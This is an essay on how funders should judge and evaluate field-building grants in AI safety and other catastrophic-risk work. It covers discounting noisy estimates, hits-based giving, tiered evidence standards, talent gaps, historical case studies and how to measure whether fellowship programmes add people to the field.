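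*Thoughts on the meta trap* treats a literal Club Club as a lesser concern, because a chain of organisations normally ends in direct work unless one of them changes course drastically. The more likely failure is that the chain leads to much less direct work than its backers expected. Stefan Schubert, commenting on Hurford's post, doubted the danger altogether. Schubert argued that people tend to undervalue indirect work because its effects are harder to see, and that progress since the Scientific Revolution has come with a huge increase in such work.

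The meta trap is mainly a problem with a whole portfolio. A grant for another course may be excellent when few people work on a hazard, but poor when graduates can't find jobs. A funder can guard against the trap by asking how many graduates do direct work and how many go on to recruit or train others, rather than by raising the bar for every course, which would also block good ones.

### Why noisy estimates should shrink

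The best general argument for caution is statistical. Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) illustrates it with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because few restaurants are that good and three reviews are weak evidence that one is. Karnofsky thinks donors should treat estimates of a charity's value the same way.

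A funder can apply this to grants by scoring each one as the base-10 logarithm of its value relative to a typical grant, the benchmark. A grant worth ten times the benchmark scores 1, and one worth a hundred times the benchmark scores 2. Suppose the funder's prior, meaning the distribution of scores it expects before looking at a proposal, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. About two thirds of grants would then be worth between a third and three times the benchmark.

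An estimate adds information to the prior, but it also contains error. If the error is normal with standard deviation *s*, and the estimated score is *x*, Bayes' rule gives

*adjusted score = x × 0.5² / (0.5² + s²)*

A proposal with an estimated value of ten times the benchmark has *x* = 1. If *s* is 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.5, and the median value is about 3.2 times the benchmark. If *s* is 1.5, the adjusted score is only 0.1, and the median value is about 1.3 times the benchmark. To reach a median of 3.2 times, the noisier proposal would need an estimated score of 5, or a raw estimate of 100,000 times the benchmark.

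| Error (*s*) | Estimate is usually right to within a factor of | Median value after adjustment | Expected value after adjustment | Raw estimate needed for a median of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 316 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 100,000 |

All the values are multiples of the benchmark, and "usually" means about two times in three. The expected values are higher than the medians because a few grants may turn out far better than the rest. The penalty for noise is smaller for a funder who cares about expected value, though still large. To match an expected value of 4.4, the noisiest proposal would need a raw estimate of about 7,000 times the benchmark.

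Long chains produce some of this noise, but a funder's uncertainty about each link matters more than the number of links, so a shorter chain is not always better. When errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale. Four links with an error of 0.25 each therefore give a combined error of 0.5. Reaching a combined error of 1.5 would take 36 such links, or four links with an error of 0.75 each.

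Choosing among many proposals makes things worse, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a large error in its favour, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 proposals are all worth exactly the benchmark. With an error of 0.5, the best-looking one will typically seem about 17 times as good as the benchmark, and with an error of 1.5, about 5,000 times. A funder can't avoid the curse by leaving out the numbers. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

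The adjustment depends on the prior, and nobody knows the right one. GiveWell asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and notes that none of those averages is known. The choice can matter a great deal. BeerAdvocate, a review site that pulls each beer's score towards the average, apparently once weakened that pull, and its rankings changed dramatically. Karnofsky concluded that donors can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula. The numbers above are best used to see how strongly an answer depends on error, not to rank two similar grants.

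The formula applies equally to field-building and direct work. The estimate for a vague vaccine proposal should shrink as much as the estimate for an equally vague fellowship proposal. A funder who adjusts every estimate for its own error can hold all grants to the same standard, and weakly supported grants will be less likely to meet it.

### Arguments for a lower bar

A funder who insists on strong evidence may miss the best grants. Karnofsky made this case in 2016, describing Open Philanthropy's approach as "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if the potential benefit was large enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Strong evidence usually takes years and a lot of money to collect, so by the time an idea has it, other funders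 are probably already supporting it.

Hits-based giving has some impressive historical successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the early research that led to the contraceptive pill when hardly anybody else would. A fair test would also count the failures. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem but argued that the examples did not come from a huge pool. In December 2016, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often the approach works.

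Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current account of the policy, is more cautious than its title suggests. The funder suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts that this is a practical reason to favour safer grants. It doesn't require conventional evidence, but it requires clear goals and turns down projects if it can't tell what success would look like. It also lists disappointments. For example, it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the proposed government funding was never authorised.

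Hits-based giving can be consistent with the statistics if the value of grants varies enough. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, so that about 2% of grants are worth more than 100 times the benchmark. A proposal with a raw estimate of 10 then has an expected value of 10.7 if the error is 0.5, and 12.7 if the error is 1.5. The noisier proposal has the higher expected value because a precise estimate of 10 practically rules out a true value of 1,000, while a noisy one leaves it possible.

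So the disagreement between supporters and critics of hits-based giving may be about how much grants vary in value. But the wider prior implies that even a grant picked at random has an expected value of 14 times the benchmark, and about 60% of that comes from the 2% of grants worth more than 100 times the benchmark. A funder who relies on this prior should have some reason to think that successes that large exist in this kind of work, and that failures won't do comparable harm.

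Delay does harm of its own, and some funders think that harm is growing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, citing urgency about AI and biosecurity, shortened its grant investigations and reduced approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI staff in spring 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year. If nobody fills the job, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

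One commenter on that post, Scott, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that good organisations can still be short of money because they are waiting for an investigation, want other funders, or would use extra money at less than the required return. A funder with too few staff can therefore cause delays even when it demands little evidence. Asking for less paperwork would shorten the queue somewhat, but it wouldn't show which organisations meet the required return.

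People who expect advanced AI soon have a particular reason to hurry field-building. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new researchers need time before they can do useful work, and new institutions need years to earn trust. The post concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. But the same delays can also count against a grant. If AI will transform the world in two years, a programme whose graduates need four years to become useful is too late to help.

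A funder should also consider what happens if AI takes longer to develop. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely each timeline is from how much a given strategy could achieve in it. Even if a short timeline is likely, a grant may do more good in a longer one.

An article in Stanford Social Innovation Review suggests comparing action now with action later through an "issue discount rate" for each cause. Suppose a grant loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. Investigating for three more months then loses about 5% of the value, which is an acceptable loss if the investigation has a fair chance of preventing a bad grant. If the value instead halves every year, three months of delay loses 16% and a year-long pilot loses half. In that case, a funder should probably start the project and collect the evidence while it runs.

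A demand for data can also push money towards whatever is easy to count. A fundraising charity can report the dollars it raised within a year, but a group designing a treaty may have nothing comparable to report for ten years. Even in field-building, targets can distort the work. *Thoughts on the meta trap* gives a hypothetical example in which local groups seeking more giving pledges offer students free food and then press them to sign. The number of pledges rises, but many of the students soon drop out. The post claims only that a weaker version of this was believable.

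### Better arguments, better data or higher expected value

A funder that asks for "stronger evidence" should say what it wants, because the phrase can mean several things. Often it wants a better argument. If a fellowship's organisers haven't explained who will employ the graduates, they can work this out in an afternoon, and the funder may learn that nobody is hiring. The nuclear consortium asks for this kind of argument. Providing it takes so little time that nearly every applicant should have to do it.

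The organisers could get better data by running a pilot, or by comparing graduates' careers with those of applicants who were narrowly rejected. If this reduced the error in their estimate from 1.5 to 0.5 while the estimate stayed at ten times the benchmark, the adjusted median would rise from 1.3 to 3.2. The data might also show that the programme does little, which would be just as useful to the funder. But better data costs more, and a $30,000 evaluation of a $40,000 grant makes sense only if the result will guide other spending.

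Some grants are worth making partly for what funders can learn from them. Managers of the ARM Fund say their team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted that such videos were useful. They wanted to know whether the approach could work, and they now consider the grant one of their better ones. They would not have found out if they had required evidence in advance.

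A demand for higher expected value is the easiest to misuse. If a funder requires field-builders' claimed benefits to be ten times those of direct work, applicants can comply by making more generous guesses. The funder should instead compare adjusted estimates. The rule at Meta Charity Funders is sensible when applied to adjusted estimates, because a fundraising group that can't raise much more than it spends is a worse use of money than the charities it raises money for.

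### A standard that rises with the stakes

A single standard for all cross-cutting work would be too strict for a student workshop and too lax for a new regulator. Several funders already demand more from applicants who ask for more money. On its application form, a Meta charity funding circle tells applicants to expect "a higher bar and a longer process for larger grant sizes". Meta Charity Funders tells applicants that it is wary of first grants of about $150,000 or more to projects without much of a track record, and of projects that want to more than double their budget after less than a year of demonstrated success. The nuclear consortium encourages experiments in its lower tier, from $50,000 to $200,000, and expects evidence of scale and feasibility for larger grants.

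However, a grant's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A $20,000 report that describes how to make a pathogen more dangerous could do more damage than a $2 million course. Some effects are also hard to undo. A funder can stop a course after one group of students, but can't withdraw published information, and may be unable to change a body once a treaty has fixed its powers. The standard below therefore considers potential harm and reversibility as well as size. Its dollar limits roughly match those funders' practice, but they are judgement calls.

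| Grant | What the funder should have before paying |
|---|---|
| Under $50,000, easy to stop, little possible harm | A short chain of steps to lower risk, a capable team, and one result to check within a year |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | Also, results from a pilot or a similar project, and a result that would end the funding |
| $200,000 to $1 million | Also, an estimate adjusted for error, and evidence about what would happen without the grant |
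| Over $1 million, or hard to reverse at any size | Also, payment in stages where possible, an evaluation plan agreed in advance, and an outside reviewer |
| Serious possible harm at any size | Also, a written worst case, and approval from a specialist with no stake in the project |

Funders need to test for harm separately because a good average score can hide it. At the ARM Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and −3 average 3, so the project would pass a threshold of 2.5 even though one manager thinks it harmful. The fund also tries to screen out large downside risks. A funder that tests for harm separately should find out why the fourth manager objected before looking at the average. Similarly, the nuclear consortium requires applicants for monitoring projects to explain why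 greater transparency would lower nuclear risk and not accidentally raise it.

When delay would do harm, the funder can ask for the same evidence later instead of asking for less. Suppose a new fellowship requests $900,000 over three years and has no results yet. The funder could release $150,000 for the first group, agree now on how many graduates must be in relevant work a year after finishing, and decide on most of the remaining money once that result is known. It might pay for a second group in the meantime so that the staff don't leave. This wouldn't work for the report on pathogens, because all of the report's possible harm comes with publication, so the specialist's review has to come first, however small the grant.

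## Choosing what to build in a field

A fellowship for beginners may be the wrong thing to build, even with carefully staged funding, if the field already has more trained juniors than its employers can supervise. The field may instead need experienced managers, which the fellowship won't produce.

### The options

Field-builders have a fairly standard set of options. The last column of the table is a judgement about when each is likely to disappoint.

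| Option | What it can add | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | People who know the main problems and arguments | The next stage already turns most applicants away |
| Mentored research fellowship | Junior researchers with a finished project and a reference | Experienced mentors are scarce |
| University group | Students who consider the field before choosing a career | The field needs results within a year or two |
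| Event or workshop | Contacts, and a push for people already thinking of moving | Participants have no job or programme to go to next |
| Shared office | Daily contact between organisations | The field is too scattered to fill it |
| Journal | A place to publish, and academic credit for doing so | Few people are producing research |
| Senior hiring | Mentors, managers and people with political experience | Employers cannot pay them or do not trust outsiders |
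| Public writing | Wide awareness, and a first contact for many recruits | Little technical work stands behind it |

Programmes of the same type can fill different gaps. Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI spend three months on a supervised research project, and some are established professionals who are new to the subject, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* brought in academic philosophers because the organisers thought AI safety suffered from unclear concepts. MATS, best known for pairing new AI safety researchers with mentors, also has a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving (MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*).

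### Finding out what is missing

Funders should begin by assessing the field, according to *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, a guide from the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise, evaluators later have to ask people to describe the field as it was ten years earlier, which they find very hard. Bridgespan's *Field Building Characteristics & Actors* suggests six things to examine: the knowledge base, the people and organisations involved, their shared agenda, infrastructure, money, and links to the public sector.

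Blue Shield of California Foundation spent a year surveying and interviewing leaders in the state's domestic violence field before it put $15.2 million into strengthening the field (Cao Yu, Henderson-Frakes and Corral Peña 2016, *Building a Field*). It learned that agencies competed so fiercely for money that they hardly cooperated, and that many had no plan for replacing their leaders. It therefore paid to train leaders, strengthen organisations and build networks between them. In the last of three training groups, the share of participants with state-level leadership roles rose from 20% to 63%. But the evaluators compared participants only with their earlier selves, so some might have gained such roles without the training.

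*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), the broadest survey of the gaps in AI safety, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring. Research fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The shortages are of senior researchers who can mentor juniors, experienced heads of operations who can help organisations grow, and grantmakers, of whom only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide. Vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's requirements. Yet *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* counts only about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 fellows in 2026.

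MATS reached a similar view of mentoring from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers look for people who need hardly any supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. One suggestion was a four-week work trial, which would let employers screen four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does.

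These two sources are not independent. Żurek, who had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and warns readers about this. The finding on mentors is a little more believable because it is awkward for MATS, which trains juniors.

The claimed shortage of field-builders is more doubtful. Żurek wrote that there is almost no pool of experienced candidates outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a reader questioned this, Żurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since no community brings them together and their job titles rarely mention field-building. Another commenter objected that the environmental, labour and health movements have decades of experience in field-building, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. This objection is strong because an employer who has searched only among acquaintances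 can't tell whether candidates are scarce or the search was too narrow. Advertising a few posts to organisers from other movements would be a cheap way to find out.

A field-builder can do a small version of this research by asking ten employers which post has stayed vacant longest and why. Training may help if hundreds of people apply and none are suitable. But if suitable people apply and nobody has time to supervise them, another course will only add to the number of people waiting for a post. Sometimes existing programmes can help without anyone starting a new one. Żurek suggests that fellowships refer their best rejected applicants to similar programmes, which would cost very little.

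### The multiplier argument

The general case for field-building is that one person can bring in several others. In 2026, Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gave the example of someone who could spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's career. Persuading the friend would almost double what that person achieves in a lifetime. Bergal notes that the argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily people of similar talent can be persuaded.

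An invented example shows how much the premises matter. Suppose a researcher takes a year off to run a course. Each recruit stays in the field for ten years and does work half as valuable as the researcher's, so each contributes the equivalent of five researcher-years. If half the recruits would have joined anyway, the course adds an average of 2.5 researcher-years per recruit and needs only 0.4 recruits to break even, which is easy to achieve.

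But suppose employers can supervise only so many people, and nine in ten recruits take a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had. Each recruit is then worth a quarter of a year, and the course needs four recruits. If the researcher is also twenty times as productive as a typical recruit, it needs forty. The multiplier argument is therefore much weaker for a course that feeds a crowded part of the field, and for people whose own research is unusually good. It is stronger for a programme that produces mentors, since each mentor lets employers take on more juniors.

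Bergal supports the first premise with intuitions and admits to having no rigorous method of comparison. In 2021 Bergal split the week between grants for technical AI safety and grants for capacity-building, and judged the capacity-building team several times more effective, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks opportunities in technical research have improved since then, but still believes that many recent hires at research organisations could do more good by founding or helping to lead a field-building organisation. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of these hires were able to do this, but that those who were should strongly consider it. He also thought it was very unclear whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more to increase safety research.

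### What the career surveys show

Bergal's evidence for the second premise comes largely from two surveys about career paths that the team ran in 2020 and 2023, each with a few hundred respondents. The respondents were already working on catastrophic risk or seemed relatively likely to, and they included staff at AI companies, policy organisations and field-building groups. In one question, the team asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path, which could be anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

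Of the 329 people in the 2023 results, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, 12% named effective altruism conferences, and 11% named the work of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

These results are decent evidence that such programmes are a common route into the field. They also count against the idea that careers are too chaotic to influence deliberately. The question was open-ended, so the team did not prompt respondents with its own grantees' names.

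The survey can't show how often the programmes work, because it mostly missed people who attended one and then did something else. 82 respondents named a university group. If those groups had reached 1,000 students, the success rate would be about 8%, but if they had reached 20,000, it would be 0.4%. The 60% figure also partly reflects how much of the field the team funds. A funder that supported every university group and conference would get a high score even if most respondents would have entered the field anyway.

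Surveys like this describe the programmes of several years ago, when the respondents were choosing their careers, so a low score doesn't mean that a programme failed. For example, only 2% named MATS, which was still quite new at the time of the survey.

Marius Hobbhahn's career, one of those Bergal describes, shows why "influence" is hard to interpret. He received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, then studied computer science and machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023, and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The grant and the fellowship may well have been important, but he had been preparing for years, so they probably sped up or redirected his career in the field rather than creating it. To separate these effects,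 an evaluator needs to compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

### Fields that philanthropists built

There is also some historical evidence, which doesn't depend on participants' opinions of their own careers. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at how several young fields grew and concluded that the obvious methods often work. For an academic field, those are workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

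Bioethics is his most thorough case. Funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and many students learned the subject from the bioethicists' textbooks.

American judges and officials also had nobody but bioethicists to consult on ethical questions, because the American Medical Association had left these to each doctor's conscience. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. Funding probably mattered, but it might have achieved little if doctors had already been giving this advice. A field-builder can look for a similar gap by finding out whom officials now consult about a risk, and whether that person has time to study it.

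The conservative legal movement in the United States succeeded after its funders changed their strategy. They first backed regional law firms, but the firms' local business allies dropped their free-market principles whenever government help suited them. A 1980 report by Michael Horowitz urged donors to organise by issue, compete for influence in universities, and stop favouring activities that were easy to measure but ineffective. Many foundations followed the advice, and some of their money went to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and law students. The related field of law and economics had already done well, thanks in large part to one organiser and fundraiser, Henry Manne. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his training seminars.

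Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good sources existed, and he investigated most of them quickly. Fields that failed early leave fewer histories, so the cases are a poor guide to how often field-building succeeds. A field may also grow without producing the result its funders wanted. The Heising-Simons Foundation spent about $107 million on early mathematics education from 2011 to 2023. Nothmann and colleagues report that papers on the subject in leading early-childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 in 2018–2022. Over roughly the same period, American fourth-graders' mathematics scores stayed flat or fell.

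Arms control is the closest precedent for work on catastrophic risk. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament, and the conferences and their founder won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize (Karnofsky, 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control, partly to train successors to the generation that had advised governments since the Second World War.

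People in the field disagree about how much such grants achieved. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) claims that nearly every big success in arms control began with academics or campaigners who had grant support. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president of the MacArthur Foundation, as saying that many analysts of the Cold War's end thought private support "probably did not have a major impact". These claims could both be true if grantees thought of most of the good ideas first but governments adopted them for their own reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, on the law that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, found that many histories mention the foundations' early grants to the field but don't closely examine their long-term effect.

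### What happened when MacArthur left

The nuclear case also shows that a field can lose a major funder by missing a target it had little power to reach. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work after about $30 million of final grants. Its board accepted that grantees had made a difference in many areas of policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. But the board no longer saw a way to meet its own goal of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025.

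Toma (2022) calculated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that MacArthur had been giving about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors spent on nuclear issues. Toma expected new money from Longview Philanthropy to reduce the gap left by MacArthur to about $5 million a year, but still predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

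The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives a partial answer, based on interviews with 68 people. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had replaced at least some of the money, though most were worried about the future. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. That fits Toma's prediction, but the evaluators didn't count departures, so their report doesn't show how large the brain drain was. Grants to bring in new people are easily wasted if the funder leaves before those people have secure jobs.

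The evaluators also found that the field produced plenty of publications but lacked a shared identity, had done little to build public support, and had kept the same leaders for decades. Another research fellowship would add to what the field already does well. Nuclear organisations mainly need money and a way for newcomers to rise, whereas AI safety has money and newcomers but too few people to supervise them. A programme that works in one field may therefore not suit the other.

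### How field-building goes wrong

AI safety depends on one funder even more than the nuclear field did. MacArthur provided about a third of private nuclear funding, while Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Coefficient Giving also avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its public position, and those projects may find no other funder. Training more grantmakers there would speed up decisions but wouldn't make the field less dependent on it.

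Having several funders only partly protects a field, because they may all leave for the same reason. Persbo and Seyle report that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994, after the Cold War ended. A field is vulnerable when many of its organisations would have to close within a year if the largest funder left, or if an event changed every funder's mind at once.

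Dependence on one service provider carries a similar risk. Kairos had three staff at the start of the year and has since raised $50 million. It supports university groups and runs AI safety's largest research training programme, a series of career workshops and, with a partner, a residency for generalists (Kairos, 2026). Having one organisation do all this may be efficient, but a mistake in how it selects people could affect several routes into the field.

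A field can also recruit people who all think alike. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that this has happened in the study of existential risk. They object to what they call its techno-utopian approach, which combines three views: that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, that humans should explore becoming something more advanced, and that effects on the far future can matter most. They point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe could include a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress, and they doubt that many people would agree with that.

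Some critics worry that existential risk research relies on simple lists of threats and on expected value, and neglects better methods from climate science and disaster risk reduction. They also worry that it might recommend responses that do more harm than good. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction, to use a wider range of methods, and to let citizens deliberate about the resulting policies.

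Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that scholars only explore ideas and don't make decisions, and answer that these scholars deliberately seek influence and already have some at the United Nations and in the British government. Their answer is convincing, since influence on decisions is much of what field-builders pay for. Their charge of elitism is weaker. They define an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that definition, a panel of climate scientists with such power would also be an elite.

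Another reply is that much of the practical work doesn't need these values. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on pandemics and AI safety, for example, leaves out the far future. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that many moral theories give reasons to care about extinction. But values affect which hazard a field puts first. Ord thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, so a field that counts only existential catastrophes will give it far less attention.

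A field is likely to stay narrow if employers hire mainly through trusted acquaintances, as MATS's interviewees do. A funder should worry if nobody in a senior post rejects the field's main assumptions, or if most new staff come from the same few universities and programmes.

Some recruits may make the danger worse. Michael Dickens, commenting on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* in August 2025, cited data that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety and 10% on making AI more capable, and thought 10% was still too high. Another commenter, Holly Elmore, suggested that such programmes might do more harm than good, because she considers recruiting for the AI company Anthropic harmful.

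Taken at face value, the figures of 80% in safety work and 10% in capabilities work mean that MATS does net harm only if the average capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. The true threshold depends on what these people would have done otherwise. Suppose half of the safety workers would have entered the field anyway. The threshold then rises to 40 times if nine in ten of the capabilities workers would also have taken such jobs anyway, and falls to four times if none would have. A programme should therefore ask applicants about their career plans before they start, so that it can tell whether many who had no plans to build more capable AI end up doing so, which would be a problem. It should also record each graduate's actual role, because a job at an AI company can be in safety or capabilities research. *Where do AI Safety Fellows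 go?* presents a dataset of more than 600 alumni that could help with this, but lists their retention after one, two and three years as an open question.

Field-building can also damage a field's reputation. Muehlhauser describes how early advocates of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields who might otherwise have supplied recruits and research money. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain that this hostility slowed either field, since scientists also had good reason to doubt the central claims. Even so, it is a warning sign when experts in a neighbouring subject start to refuse invitations or complain that press coverage overstates the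 research.

Bergal acknowledges that field-building can misrepresent ideas to the public, put off sympathetic people, and give power to people who make the field worse. One example is Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Bergal's best guess is still that work on catastrophic risk has had a very positive effect overall. A funder can watch for colleagues who excuse someone's conduct because that person brings in money or attention, and can ask former staff, who have less to lose by answering frankly.

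## Measuring whether a training programme added people to the field

Organisers of AI safety training programmes can usually report how many of their graduates work in the field. They rarely know how many of those graduates would be working there anyway, or who would otherwise have the jobs. Without this information, a funder can't tell whether a programme builds the field or is just good at picking people who were about to join it.

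### What programmes publish about their results

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited what 17 of them had published. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

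Headline figures are hard to interpret without definitions and sample sizes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. MATS's figure of about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security is clearer, but the programme selects people who already want to do this work. In one of its surveys, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

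The audit covered only public documents, so some programmes may have better evidence than they have published. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, responded by publishing an assessment it had used in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group, though ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

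### The reply from MATS

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, rather than to recruit people who would never have joined. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not published the results. Kidd thought that randomising admission would have serious drawbacks, because MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best applicants, and because Kidd expects AI to reach human level within a few years, so a weaker cohort now could do lasting damage.

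Acceleration is a reasonable goal. Thomas-Walters pointed out that evaluators can measure it by recording how long fellows and rejected applicants each take to get a first job in the field. Checking both groups more than once would also help to separate acceleration from recruitment. If the fellows are ahead at 18 months but the rejected applicants have caught up by 36 months, the programme brought people in sooner. If the gap remains, the programme probably added people.

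The value of acceleration relative to recruitment depends on how much time is left. Suppose 30 fellows start six months sooner than they otherwise would, and 12 others would never have joined. The acceleration adds 15 years of work in total. If everyone stays for ten years, the 12 recruits add 120 years, but if only the next two years matter, they add 24. In MATS's analysis of its alumni survey, 10% of alumni reported that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

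Kidd's point about mentors is an argument against random admission, but a programme can look up what last year's rejected applicants are doing now without admitting weaker applicants. Coefficient Giving's private evaluations may be good, but other donors can't check them, and a grantmaker that evaluates its own grantee is partly judging its own decisions. Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better, but thinks it would need evaluators with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. Evaluators need that expertise to judge whether a graduate's research is useful, but they need much less of it to count who is working in the field.

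### Entering the field and filling a role

A placement adds someone to the field only if they would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the role. If an equally good candidate would have taken it, the result is displacement, which changes who does the job but not how much work gets done.

Evidence about displacement has to come largely from employers, and none of the 17 programmes had published any. The closest evidence is from 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15 of its headhunting placements were candidates the employer was not otherwise considering. That does not show how good the employer's next choice was. An evaluator could ask hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the graduate had not applied.

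The number of applicants for a role is a poor substitute for asking how easily the person hired could be replaced. A long list of applicants can contain almost nobody suitable, as employers find with generalist posts. Kidd reports that MATS hires about 2% of the people who apply for its operations roles, but that figure alone doesn't show that the people it hires are easy to replace.

What graduates gained from a programme also matters. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can increase the amount of good work done, whereas a stronger résumé may only help one candidate beat another, although it can save employers some of the cost of finding good people. Evaluators could estimate that saving by asking employers what they would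 otherwise have spent on the search.

Graduates who start organisations are less likely to displace anyone, because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland was more cautious about the research agenda at Timaeus, which MATS alumni also helped found. He thought the agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Founders are well placed to judge whether their work would have happened without the programme. However, their organisations may still draw staff and money away from existing ones.

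### Ways to find out what would have happened

The cheapest method, and the weakest, is to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. The results are reliable only if participants know the answer, give it frankly, and resemble those who don't reply. *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) attributes the popularity of such surveys partly to the time and expense of more rigorous evaluation. MATS advises readers to treat its alumni survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. The wording of a question matters too, because "possibly" and "probably" are very different claims. In an earlier MATS survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Coefficient Giving's career surveys also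 rely on what people believe influenced them.

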